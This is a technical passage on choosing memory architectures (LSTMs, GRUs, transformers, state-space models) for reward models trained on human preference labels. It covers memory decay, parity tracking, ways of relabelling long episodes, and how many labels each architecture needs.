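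| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

The same product affects learning, because when the loss corrects the reward at the treasure, the correction is multiplied by $f$ at each step back through the cell memory to the key. With small initial weights and no bias, the forget gate starts near 0.5. Since $0.5^{100}$ is about $10^{-30}$, a key 100 steps earlier would get almost no training signal along this path. A simple precaution is to start the gate's bias at about 4.6, which puts the gate at 0.99.

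Fading is not inevitable, though, because an LSTM can keep rewriting what it remembers. Suppose it stores 1 when the agent has the key and -1 when it doesn't. Let the forget gate be 0.95, the input gate 0.05, the output gate 1, and the candidate $\tanh(5h_{t-1})$, which is very close to 1 or -1 depending on the sign of the memory. With the key, the next value is

$$0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times 1 = 1$$

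and without it the value stays at -1 in the same way. If something knocks the memory down to 0.8, the next step raises it to 0.81, and it keeps climbing back towards 1. The forget gate is the one that would otherwise have left 0.6% after 100 steps. The table therefore applies to quantities that the network stores passively, such as a running count. A yes-or-no fact can last indefinitely if training finds a solution like this one.

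Training often does find one. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested networks on remembering a single bit, which is close to remembering the key. Each sequence has 512 symbols, in pairs of an instruction and a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" requires the network to output the last stored bit. One instruction in ten was a write in the training data, but only one in a hundred was in the hardest long-range test, so the networks had to hold the bit for much longer. A one-layer LSTM made no mistakes in any of 100 training runs. Transformers trained on 20 times as much data got most answers right but made scattered errors, on short gaps as well as long ones. Methods that sharpen attention cut the errors by a factor of ten but did not eliminate them.

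This evidence is old for this field, and it comes from noiseless symbols with a correct answer at every read, whereas a preference label gives one bit for two whole segments. The experiment shows that an LSTM's memory can be extremely reliable once trained, but it provides little evidence about whether a few hundred preference labels would be enough to train it.

### Direct access and its cost

In a transformer, the treasure step can attend directly to the key step, whether the gap is 5 steps or 95. Before training, attention is roughly even, so each of 100 steps gets about 1% of it. The learning signal to the key is then around a hundred times weaker than if the key were the only step, but still far stronger than a signal scaled by $10^{-30}$.

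Longer segments still dilute attention. In the earlier attention example, a dot product of 10 kept the key's share at 0.996 among 100 steps. Among 1,000 steps, the share would be 0.957, or 0.129 if the dot product were 5. Liu and colleagues give dilution as one cause of the scattered errors. They also show that even attention restricted to the single best match can pick the wrong step, so dilution is probably not the only cause.

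Direct access requires comparing every token with every earlier one. The Preference Transformer uses two tokens per timestep, so a 100-step segment has 200 tokens and requires 20,100 comparisons in each attention head, including each token with itself. A 1,000-step segment would require 2,001,000, about a hundred times as many, while an LSTM would make only ten times as many updates.

### A switch that flips at each press

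Remembering a key is easy in one respect, because nothing that happens after the agent gets it changes the answer. The hidden switch in Early and colleagues' toy problem is harder to track, because each press reverses its position. The switch is on after an odd number of presses and off after an even number, so missing one press makes every later answer wrong. Computer scientists call this problem parity. It is the simplest case of state tracking, which means working out something's current state from a sequence of changes to it.

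An LSTM can track whether the switch is on with one memory number. The input gate is $p_t$, the forget gate is $1-p_t$, and the candidate is $\tanh(-5h_{t-1})$, where $p_t$ is 1 when someone presses the switch and 0 otherwise. The memory keeps its value until a press, which replaces it with a number of the opposite sign and magnitude close to 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) write in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that LSTMs can track the state of any finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of possible states and definite rules for moving between them. LSTMs can also learn parity from examples. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), one-layer recurrent networks learned five parities at once, on sequences of 20 steps, with fewer than 20 hidden units.

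Whether a transformer can compute parity at every length depends on its depth. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no one-layer transformer can. They counted how many of the $n$ inputs would change the output if flipped individually. For parity, all $n$ would. A single attention layer's output depends on the inputs only through a fixed number of weighted averages, and flipping one input among many usually moves an average too little to change the output. For any function that one layer can compute, the average count therefore grows only about as fast as $\sqrt n$ (times a power of $\log n$). They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length, using ordinary softmax attention and a causal mask.

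For recorded data, Kim and colleagues used a Preference Transformer with one causal layer, in which each step's reward is a linear function of that layer's output. Apart from layer normalisation, which the theorem's model omits, this is the kind of network that cannot track the switch at every length. It might still track the switch at one fixed length. Uniform attention over 100 steps gives the share of steps with a press, and a wide enough feed-forward network could map 0.37 to "on" and 0.38 to "off". But that function is awkward to learn and would be wrong at any other length.

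Even when a transformer can represent parity, training rarely finds the solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) links this to the shape of the loss, and contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, which learn parity easily and still work on longer sequences. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) likewise describes parity as expressible by a softmax transformer but extremely difficult to train. If a reward depends on a switch like this, an LSTM is the safer choice.

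### When more depth is needed

Transformers of fixed depth face a stricter limit when the order of changes matters. An example is tracking five balls in five places from a record that lists only which two places were swapped at each step. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why a fixed-depth transformer cannot do this over arbitrarily long sequences. Such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds. The swap problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NC¹, which almost nobody in the field believes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the intuition that attention cannot combine a sequence of updates with full sensitivity to their order unless it adds layers as the sequence grows. A one-layer recurrent network can represent a solution, and Merrill and colleagues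 found that it also learns one.

The words "arbitrarily long" matter because preference segments are short. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 32 layers are enough for a transformer to track any finite-state machine for 107 steps, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Each doubling of the length takes roughly four more layers. A guarantee for a 100-step segment would therefore take about 32 layers, whereas the usual Preference Transformer has one. But the guarantee covers even the hardest machines, and simpler rules need far less depth.

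Recurrent networks have the opposite weakness, because their hidden state has a fixed size. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) identifies practically relevant tasks that a small transformer can represent but a recurrent network of similar size cannot when the sequence is long relative to the network. Rewarding an agent for never visiting the same place twice might be one such task, because the hidden state would have to store the whole route, while attention could look up each earlier position.

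It is unclear how much of this matters for human preferences. It is easy to think of rules about whether something has happened, or for how long, but rules that depend on an odd number of presses are rarer, and none of the robot tasks in the published comparisons obviously contains one. For segments of 100 steps, a network is probably limited more by what it can learn from the available labels than by what it can represent.

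### Four ways to relabel a long episode

Relabelling raises a different problem because the model has to produce rewards for stretches longer than those it was trained on. There are four main procedures for doing this.

- Feed the whole episode through the model at once.
- Cut the episode into chunks of the training length and treat each as a separate segment.
- Slide a window along the episode and keep only the reward for its last step, as Kim and colleagues do.
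- Process the episode in order and carry the hidden state forward, which requires a recurrent model.

For an LSTM, feeding in the whole episode and carrying the hidden state forward are the same calculation, and give the same rewards.

The key and treasure example shows how the procedures differ. Suppose the training length is 100 and the agent enters the key zone at step 20. It visits the treasure briefly at step 105 and again at step 150.

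| Procedure | What the model reads for step 105 | What the model reads for step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode, transformer | steps 1 to 105, key included, untrained positions after 100 | steps 1 to 150, key included, untrained positions after 100 |
| Chunks of 100 | steps 101 to 105, no key | steps 101 to 150, no key |
| Sliding window of 100 | steps 6 to 105, key included | steps 51 to 150, no key |
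| Hidden state carried forward | step 105 and a summary of everything before | step 150 and a summary of everything before |

Chunking loses the key at step 105, even though the gap is only 85 steps, well within the training length. A sliding window avoids this problem, but its length is still fixed, so the key is in the window at step 119 and gone at step 120. If the agent stood in the treasure zone throughout, a transformer that had learned the rule perfectly would reward it through step 119 and then stop.

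The LSTM has no fixed context window, but by step 150 it has had to remember the key for 130 steps. A passive memory with a forget gate of 0.99 would have decayed to 27% of its original value, while one that refreshes itself could still be intact. The labels cover neither outcome, because no training segment required the network to remember anything for more than 99 steps.

The labels also can't settle which answer is right, because a person who watches 100-step clips never sees a 130-step gap. The LSTM's extrapolation is correct if the key works forever, but the sliding window might be closer to what the person wanted if they would have expected the key to expire. Clips therefore need to be at least as long as the dependencies that matter.

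Segments usually start in the middle of an episode, which creates a further mismatch. The LSTM begins each segment with an empty hidden state, whatever the agent did earlier. A clip of steps 101 to 200 would show the treasure but not the key. The person judging the clip would not know whether the agent had the key, so some labels will contradict the rule.

### What the procedures cost

The compute requirements below are for one 1,000-step episode and a training length of 100. The sliding window needs 901 positions, because the causal mask lets the first window supply the first 100 rewards.

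| Procedure | Transformer tokens | Attention comparisons per head | LSTM updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 2,000 | 2,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten chunks | 2,000 | 201,000 | 1,000 |
| Sliding window | 180,200 | 18,110,100 | 90,100 |
| Hidden state carried forward | does not apply | does not apply | 1,000 |

For a network this small, chunking saves too little time to matter much, even though the sliding window processes 90 times as many tokens. A causal layer of width 256 needs roughly 0.8 million multiplications per token, plus about 500 per comparison across all heads. An episode therefore needs about 150 billion multiplications with a sliding window and 1.7 billion with chunks. Some of the standard locomotion datasets have a million steps, or a thousand such episodes. With a sliding window, a graphics card that manages ten trillion multiplications a second would need about 15 seconds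 of arithmetic for all of them. Even with real overheads, the total would be far below the hour that training an agent takes.

The amount of computation matters more when the reward model is much larger, when it processes images, or when the agent needs its reward immediately. In that last case, the LSTM makes one update per step, while the transformer has to reprocess 200 tokens.

### A reward that repeated every 200 steps

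Tu and colleagues give the clearest published warning about relabelling in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a memoryless reward model and a Preference Transformer for locomotion tasks, using crowdsourced labels on 200-step segments. On the medium-replay datasets, agents that learned from the transformer's rewards did worse than those that learned from the memoryless model's, and their scores fluctuated more during training.

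To find out why, they plotted both models' rewards over a 712-step episode in which Hopper jumps along and finally falls. The memoryless reward followed the jumps, the landings and the fall. The transformer's reward barely responded to them, and instead rose and fell every 200 steps for the first 600 steps.

Tu and colleagues attribute the problem to episode length. They write that cutting the episode into 200-step pieces avoids the untrained position embeddings that spoil whole-episode labelling, but makes the reward periodic. The pattern fits their claim about periodicity very well, since 712 steps make three full pieces and a remainder, and the repetition lasts for exactly three pieces.

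Unseen positions cannot be what produces the repetition, however. Inside a 200-step piece, every position is one the network trained on. A better candidate is the way that preference labels leave part of the reward undetermined. Let $g(t)$ be any function of the position within a segment, and add it to every per-step reward. With an equal-weight sum, the score becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t + g(t)\big) = S(\sigma) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} g(t)$$

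Both segments in a pair gain the same amount from $g$, so the preference probabilities don't change and the labels can't remove it. With importance weights, the cancellation is exact only if the two segments have the same weights, but close whenever the weights are similar. A network with position embeddings can easily learn such a function by accident. Chunking then repeats $g$ every $H$ steps of the episode. Resetting the history at each boundary could add to the effect, because the model has little context at the start of a chunk and a lot at the end.

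If this is right, the sliding window of Kim and colleagues has an advantage besides its longer view. After the first window, it always reads the reward at position $H$, so $g$ adds the same constant, $g(H)$, each time and doesn't distort the shape of the reward. Tu and colleagues discuss labelling the whole episode and cutting it up, but report no run with a sliding window. Their experiment is good evidence that careless relabelling can ruin a transformer's rewards, but weaker evidence against the transformer itself. The plot also covers only one episode.

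Memoryless models can also produce nearly flat rewards, so this fault is not peculiar to transformers. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the raw rewards from Tu and colleagues' memoryless model hardly differed from one state to the next. The researchers had to normalise three such models separately and average them to get a useful signal.

### Getting past the training length

Overlapping the chunks is the improvement that adds the least computation. With 100-step windows that start every 50 steps, one keeps all the rewards from the first window and those from the last 50 positions of each later window. Every step after the first window then has at least 50 earlier steps as context. An episode of 1,000 steps takes 19 windows and 3,800 tokens, just under twice as many tokens as chunking without overlap. The position effect could still repeat every 50 steps, so comparing the result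 with a full sliding window on a few episodes would be a useful check. Even with overlap, the model can't use context from further back than one window.

Relative position embeddings encode how far apart two steps are instead of their absolute positions, so the pair at steps 120 and 100 gets the same encoding as the pair at steps 30 and 10. This should remove most of $g$, and it allows longer inputs without introducing untrained step numbers. It is still unclear how well the model works at distances greater than the training length. In the example, the treasure at step 150 would still be 130 steps from the key, a distance that never occurred in training. Limiting attention to the last 100 steps avoids such distances, but the key is then out of range when the agent reaches the treasure. The benefit of relative positions seems to be untested for reward models trained on preferences.

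Training on segments of different lengths addresses the problem more directly, but each label has to fit the segment it is attached to. If a person preferred a 100-step clip because of something at step 15, a crop of the last 60 steps keeps the label but loses the reason for it. It is better to show people clips of several lengths. A milder option is to number the steps in each training segment from a random starting point, which exposes the network to larger step numbers without cropping anything. This helps the network handle unfamiliar step numbers, but doesn't help it use information from further back.

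Recurrent models have no position embeddings but may still fail on long inputs, so they need a different remedy. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) traces this failure to hidden states that the network never reached in training. A network trained only on runs that start from a zero state and stop after 100 steps learns to read only the states it can reach in that time. If the state keeps growing or drifting after that, the reward head receives inputs it was never trained to interpret.

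The remedy is to start some training sequences from the final state of a previous sequence. A related method splits a long sequence into pieces and passes the state from each piece to the next, but stops gradients at the boundary. With only 100 extra training steps, both methods let several kinds of recurrent language model handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the states stayed about the same beyond that length after the extra training.

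For a reward model, the natural approach is to run the LSTM over the part of the episode before the clip and use the resulting state as the starting point. This is easy with stored episodes, but it gives the model information that the person didn't have. If the key appears in the earlier steps but not in the clip, the person judges the clip without knowing about the key, and training may teach the model to ignore the key. Showing the person the earlier steps too, perhaps sped up, would give them the same information as the model.

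### State-space models as a third option

Since about 2021, researchers have developed a family of models that sit between the two designs. A state-space model carries a hidden state like an LSTM, but updates it linearly:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In S4, an early state-space model, the matrices are fixed after training. In Mamba, the best-known one, they depend on the current input $x_t$. In both, the matrices don't depend on the previous state $h_{t-1}$, so the recurrence can be expanded into a sum over all the inputs and every step of a training sequence can be computed in parallel. This makes training fast, and an LSTM does not allow it. At relabelling time, the model still makes one quick update per step and can carry its state through an episode of any length.

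No state-space reward model trained on people's comparisons of behaviour seems to have been published. The nearest work, *Mamba as Decision Maker* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), trains a Mamba network to predict an agent's next action from its past states, its past actions and the return still to be earned. On Hopper medium, the network scored 85.7 against 68.4 for a transformer trained in the same way, but most of the other locomotion results were close. Learning to choose actions from a million recorded steps differs from learning a reward from a few hundred comparisons, so these results show only that the architecture can process recorded behaviour.

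A drawback of the linear update is that a state-space model has no equivalent of the self-refreshing memory, because its next state can't be a nonlinear function of the current one. To keep the key, it must hold the relevant entry of $A_t$ very near 1. Mamba can do this by choosing $A_t$ from the input, but it can't recover any information it loses.

Dadwal, in *The Illusion of State*, gives the exact rate at which memory fades for a stable matrix. After $k$ steps, the memory is proportional to $k^{m-1}\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue and $m$ measures how strongly the matrix chains entries together. With $\rho=0.95$ and $m=1$, the memory is 0.6% after 100 steps, the same as for the LSTM's passive memory. With $m=2$, an input passed from one entry to the next still has an effect of $100\times0.95^{99}=0.62$. But Mamba's matrices are diagonal and have no chains, so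 $m$ is always 1.

The switch causes more serious trouble. A standard Mamba keeps its diagonal entries between 0 and 1. Under repeated presses, its state then either settles down or grows steadily, and with finite precision, an odd number of presses eventually looks the same as an even number. Grazzi and colleagues fixed this by allowing entries down to -1. Their solution needs a single number:

$$h_t = \begin{cases} h_{t-1} & \text{no press}\\ 1 - h_{t-1} & \text{press}\end{cases}$$

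The state starts at 0 and switches between 1 and 0 with each press. In their experiment, models trained on sequences of up to 40 steps improved from chance to a perfect score on sequences of up to 256 steps. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) adds that the negative entry and the dependence on the input must be in the same layer.

S4 and Mamba cannot solve the swapped-balls problem for sequences of every length, for the same reason as transformers. Merrill and colleagues showed that a full transition matrix chosen by the input is enough to solve it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues more generally that recurrence is necessary but not sufficient for tracking arbitrary states, and that its most popular form is inadequate. Some recent designs therefore mix layer types, such as Olmo Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent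 layers. *M$^2$RNN* (2026) returns to a nonlinear update with a larger, matrix-shaped state.

For clips of 100 or 200 steps, training a state-space model in parallel saves little time, because an LSTM already trains quickly on sequences that short. The case for a state-space model would be much stronger with clips of several thousand steps, where attention requires a lot of compute and an LSTM is slow to train.

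### What to look for in a plot of reward over time

Most of these failures are easy to see before any agent trains on the rewards if per-step reward is plotted over a few complete episodes, next to the video and the memoryless model's rewards, with a line at each multiple of the training segment length.

- A pattern that repeats with the training length points to chunking. Moving all the chunk boundaries by half a length should move the pattern too. If it stays where it was, it reflects something in the behaviour.
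- A sudden change in level just after the training length, at the same step in every episode, suggests untrained positions.
- If the reward for unchanged behaviour drops exactly one training length after an important event, the event has left the window. In the example, this would happen at step 120.
- A smooth decline after an event is typical of a fading recurrent memory. Waiting in the treasure zone for 200 steps makes a good test, and the decline gives a rough estimate of the forget gate.
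- If the reward drifts steadily late in long episodes, the hidden state may have left the range it covered in training. Plotting the size of the hidden state over the same steps will usually confirm this.
- Isolated spikes while the robot does nothing unusual may be attention errors like those in the one-bit memory test. Changing an irrelevant earlier step slightly should make them jump around.
- A reward that stays flat through a fall is a bad sign in any model. If the memoryless model reacts and the model with memory does not, the relabelling procedure is the first thing to check.

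It also helps to relabel the same episode in two ways, such as with a sliding window and with a carried hidden state, and plot the difference in reward. An LSTM should give identical rewards under both for the first 100 steps. After that, any gap comes from what happened before the window or from hidden states beyond the training length. Moving the key visit from step 20 to step 60 would put it inside the window at step 150 and show how much of the gap it accounts for.

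## How many preference labels each needs

People can label fewer pairs of clips in an hour when the clips are longer. The 100-step clips used by Kim and colleagues lasted three seconds, so a 1,000-step clip would last thirty, and a person watching two side by side could judge at most 120 pairs an hour. It therefore matters whether a recurrent model or a transformer learns more from a few hundred labels, but published experiments do not settle this. Indirect evidence slightly favours small recurrent models when both kinds are trained from scratch, but most of it comes from agents with memory rather than reward models.

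### What a learning curve would show

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the number of labels it trained on. Comparing the two architectures would require training both on the same labelled pairs and plotting each one's accuracy on held-out pairs and the agent's score. The horizontal gap between the two architectures' curves shows how many more labels one needs to match the other. If a GRU reached 75% accuracy with 200 labels and a transformer reached it with 400, the transformer would need twice as many labels for that accuracy, although the curves might still cross with more labels. The agent's score needs its own curve because predicting preferences more accurately doesn't guarantee better per-step rewards.

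Kim and colleagues do not report such curves. They used one label count for each dataset:

| Dataset | Labels | Reported human time |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| AntMaze, large | 1,000 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 500 | up to 10 minutes |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 100 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Robosuite, one operator | 100 | up to 10 minutes |
| Robosuite, six operators | 500 | up to 10 minutes |

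Some of these times are hard to believe. Judging 500 pairs in ten minutes leaves 1.2 seconds for each, less than half the length of a clip, while judging 100 pairs in an hour leaves 36 seconds. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, even the largest set would take less than an hour and a half: 100 labels take five to eight minutes, 500 take 25 to 42, and 1,000 take 50 to 83.

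The results don't give a learning curve because each dataset has only one label count, so the task changes along with the count. Both models scored lower on the large mazes with 1,000 labels than on the medium mazes with 100, presumably because large mazes are harder.

Papers disagree about how many labels the Preference Transformer needs. Kim and colleagues suggest that preference learning has needed so much feedback because it assumes a Markovian reward and an equal-weight sum, which implies that a model without those assumptions could need less. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the Preference Transformer among methods that need a large amount of preference data, but it does so in a review of earlier work and gives no measurement there.

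Some experiments vary the number of labels, but they leave out the recurrent model. When Choi and colleagues went from 500 to 1,000 scripted labels, the memoryless model's average improved but the Preference Transformer's did not. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* plots agents' scores, averaged over three locomotion datasets, against the fraction of 2,000 labelled pairs used. Its proposed method still performed well with fewer pairs. However, the plot compares complete methods, and the proposed one uses a memoryless reward model, so the plot can't show how memory affects the number of labels needed.

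A scripted teacher could supply thousands of labels, making it easy to plot full curves of performance against the number of labels. The results would still need checking against people's choices, since Kim and colleagues found that their scripted teacher often disagreed with the human labels on the same pairs.

### A bound on the reward error

Theory describes how the error should fall as labels accumulate. Tu and colleagues restate a result by Zhan and colleagues for reward models fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. Let $\Delta S^*$ be the true difference between two segment scores, $\Delta\hat S$ the difference according to the fitted model, and $N$ the number of labelled pairs. In slightly simplified form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

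$$\mathbb E\big[(\Delta\hat S-\Delta S^*)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{c\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}$$

The average on the left is over new pairs drawn in the same way as the labelled ones, and $c$ is a constant. The model class size $\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different reward functions the network can represent. The bound depends on $\mathcal N$ only through its logarithm, so squaring $\mathcal N$ roughly doubles the number of labels needed for the same guarantee.

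The factor $\kappa$ depends on how much the scores of two compared segments can differ. For the Bradley-Terry model it equals $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the preference probability at the largest allowed score difference. If differences stay within 1, $\kappa$ is 5.1. If they can reach 3, $\kappa$ is 22.1, and $\kappa^2$ rises from 26 to 490. When one segment is far better, people choose it almost every time, so their choices contain little information about how much better it is.

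The squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$, apart from the logarithm, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many labels. Tu and colleagues derive a similar rate for how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. Their bound also contains a factor for how well the labelled pairs cover that policy's behaviour, and a second term that shrinks as the recorded data grows. When they trained agents on the labelled clips alone, without the other recorded episodes, the average score on nine locomotion datasets fell from 82.9 to 73.4.

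For real networks, the bound is too loose to show which of the two architectures needs fewer labels. A network with $W$ weights of 16 bits each can represent at most $2^{16W}$ functions, and the logarithm of that is about $11W$, or 8.7 million for one transformer block of width 256. With 1,000 labels, the bound on the squared error is then about $8{,}700\,c\,\kappa^2$. If score differences lie between -3 and 3, the squared error can't exceed 36 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing unless $c$ is tiny. The same is true of a GRU with half as many weights, whose bound is half as large.

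A tighter count of the functions that training reaches might help, but it would depend on the optimiser and the data as well as the architecture. Even then, knowing an upper limit on each model's error would not be enough to tell which model has the smaller error.

The result also assumes that the model class contains the true reward. A memoryless class is smaller, so its bound looks better, but it does not contain the rule about the key and the treasure. Its squared error on the key-first and treasure-first pair therefore stays at 9, however many labels it trains on.

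The guarantee for the agent also applies only to a cautious procedure that chooses the policy under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the labels. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use this procedure, because the set of consistent reward functions is hard to construct for neural networks.

### Counting weights

The sizes of the layers are easy to compare directly. With $d$ inputs and a hidden width of $d$, and ignoring biases, the counts for $d=256$ are:

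| Layer | Formula | Weights | Weights per label, with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer block | $12d^2$ | 786,432 | 786 |
| LSTM | $8d^2$ | 524,288 | 524 |
| GRU | $6d^2$ | 393,216 | 393 |

The transformer block has four $d\times d$ matrices for attention (queries, keys, values and output). Its feed-forward network widens each vector to $4d$ entries and narrows it back to $d$, which adds $8d^2$ weights. The LSTM has four sets of weights and the GRU has three, and each set has one matrix for the input and one for the previous hidden state.

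The GRU doesn't necessarily need half as many labels as the transformer block just because it is half the size. The memoryless reward model of Kim and colleagues has about 70,000 weights, or 700 per label with 100 labels, and such models often train useful agents. All of these networks have so many more weights than labels that they can fit the labels in countless ways. Their predictions on new pairs depend on which fit training tends to find, and on weight decay, dropout and early stopping.

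The designer can also choose any width. A GRU layer 362 units wide has almost exactly as many weights as the transformer block, while the LSTM that Early and colleagues used had a hidden state of only two numbers.

### Evidence from agents with memory

An agent that sees only part of its environment needs memory too, and researchers have compared many kinds of memory for such agents. But these agents learned their policies from numerical rewards, often over millions of steps, so the results are at best a hint about reward models that learn from a few hundred comparisons.

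The broadest comparison favours the GRU. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 networks on 15 tasks, including card games, mazes and balancing a pole with some measurements missing. On a scale from -1 to 1, the GRU averaged 0.349, the LSTM 0.255 and the better of two transformers 0.138. The researchers concluded that the GRU was the best general-purpose memory.

However, both transformers used linear attention, which compresses the past into a running sum of fixed size. They therefore lacked the direct access to earlier steps that is the Preference Transformer's main attraction. The study also trained every agent with the same algorithm, PPO. In the maze tasks, a memoryless network beat all the memory models almost every time, so memory may not help even in tasks that seem to need it.

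*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) compared a GRU with a transformer and a version of S4 as memories for agents that learn from episodes without rewards, then have to perform new tasks without further training. The researchers gave each memory a hidden state of 1,024 numbers and tested it on a simulated walker whose observations went blank 20% of the time. The GRU did best in every arrangement.

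The arrangement closest to a reward model gives memory only to the network that works out the task from histories labelled with rewards, and leaves the policy memoryless. The transformer and S4 worked reasonably well there, though not as well as the GRU. Training collapsed when the networks for the task and the environment's behaviour both used a transformer or both used S4. A reward model has no second memory network to train alongside it, so the collapse is weak evidence about reward models. The comparison also covers only one simulated robot and one kind of missing information.

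In *Reinforcement Learning with Fast and Forgetful Memory*, Morad, Liwicki and colleagues (2023) suggest why older recurrent networks succeed. A GRU processes inputs in order, has an explicit way to forget, and keeps its hidden state within fixed limits. These restrictions leave training with fewer possibilities to search. A transformer compares all pairs of inputs and has to learn which comparisons matter, and earlier work had found that transformers need a lot of data in reinforcement learning. The same argument could also apply to preference labels. In the example of the key and the treasure, a GRU only needs to learn when to write one number, because its design already lets it keep that number. But the argument was made to motivate a new memory design, and nobody has tested it by counting preference labels.

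A stronger reason not to carry these results over from reinforcement learning is that fitting a reward model to a fixed set of labelled pairs is supervised learning. In POPGym, Morad and colleagues found that success in supervised learning was a poor guide to success in reinforcement learning, and the reverse should also hold. A memory that is slow or unstable to train may do worse in reinforcement learning, where the data changes whenever the agent's policy changes, than in a reward model trained on a fixed set of labels.

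Wang and colleagues found that an untrained GRU often works about as well as a trained one, but this finding is relevant to the weight counts instead. One task in their October 2026 study required the agent to remember a single bit through a long delay. A GRU with frozen random weights and a trained one both always succeeded at delays of up to 128 steps, which is longer than a 100-step segment. Across 18 POPGym settings, the frozen GRU earned 88.7% of the trained one's return. The frozen part had 787,968 weights, exactly as many as two GRU layers of width 256 with their biases.

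Most of a recurrent model's weights may therefore need no labels. But the layers after the memory still had 331,778 weights to train, and training them used 20 million steps of experience. The study did not include a transformer.

### What pretraining changes

Nearly all reward models for language are transformers, but they don't start from scratch, so their prevalence may not mean that transformers learn preferences efficiently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text, remove its output layer, and add a head that produces a single number.

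Pretraining's effect on the number of labels needed is clearest when the pretrained weights stay fixed. Let $\phi^1$ and $\phi^0$ be the feature vectors that the model computes for two answers to the same question, and let $\eta$ be the weights of the new head. The reward for an answer is $\eta\cdot\phi$, so fitting the Bradley-Terry model becomes logistic regression on the difference $\phi^1-\phi^0$. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, $\eta$ has 4,096 entries, so developers have to estimate thousands of numbers from the labels instead of billions. In practice, they usually train the whole network, but it starts with features that already represent much of what people care about in an answer.

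The saving comes from the pretraining, and a pretrained recurrent network should benefit in the same way. Both kinds could first learn to predict the next state in unlabelled episodes, which are usually plentiful. A hundred labelled pairs of 100-step segments cover at most 20,000 steps, while some locomotion datasets contain a million. With fixed hidden states $h_t$, a linear head and an equal-weight sum, the segment score becomes

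$$S(\sigma) = \eta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{H} h_t$$

Fitting it is again logistic regression, with only 256 coefficients for a hidden state of width 256.

Training a network to predict the next state may lead it to discard information the person cares about. In the loop example, the key doesn't affect how the agent moves, so a network could predict every position perfectly without remembering the key, and no linear head could then recover it. Training the whole network on the preference labels might make it remember the key, but it would have to learn to do so from the labels alone. Any comparison should give both architectures the same pretraining, or the result will mostly measure the difference in pretraining.

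### Spending a small label budget

Without published curves, the practical option is to draw them for the task at hand. This could be done as follows with 600 pairs, which take 30 to 50 minutes to label at three to five seconds each.

1. Draw the pairs at random. Keep 100 for deciding when to stop training, 100 for measuring the loss, and 400 for training. Choosing pairs because one model is unsure about them would give that model an advantage.
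2. Have the person judge 50 of the pairs a second time without saying so. If 82% of the answers agree, and mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, the person errs about 10% of the time, because $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. No model can then be expected to match more than 90% of new labels.
3. Shuffle the training pairs and take the first 50, 100, 200 and 400. Each set contains the one before it, so a change along the curve comes from the added labels and not from a completely new sample.
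4. Fit a memoryless model, a small GRU or LSTM, and a one-layer transformer to each set, all with the same scoring rule. At width 64, a GRU layer has 24,576 weights and a transformer block has 49,152.
5. Repeat everything with five random seeds and three shuffles, which makes 180 fits. Kim and colleagues needed less than ten minutes to fit a much wider network to 1,000 labels, so the whole set should take well under 30 hours on one graphics card. At 400 labels every shuffle contains the same pairs, so the spread there will look too small.

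Tu and colleagues stopped training their memoryless model once its accuracy on the training pairs passed 96.8%. A network with hundreds of weights per label could reach that accuracy by memorising the pairs, so the loss on held-out pairs is a safer signal for when to stop.

The table shows how to read the result, using invented losses on the held-out pairs:

| Labels | Memoryless | GRU | Transformer |
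|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

With 50 or 100 labels, the memoryless model would be the best choice even though the task needs memory. At 400 labels, it has stopped improving and the GRU is ahead. The transformer is still behind, but it gained more than the GRU from the last doubling of labels, so the order could change with a larger set.

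A reasonable rule is to collect more labels if the last doubling reduced the best model's loss by more than twice the standard error of that reduction, and if the next doubling is likely to be worth the time. Gains usually shrink with each doubling. The GRU's loss fell by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so another 400 labels might reduce it by about 0.02 and would take someone 20 to 33 minutes. Before labelling for much longer than that, it is worth training agents on the rewards from the 200-label and 400-label models. If the agent trained with the 400-label model is no better, the problem may lie in the relabelling or in the agent.

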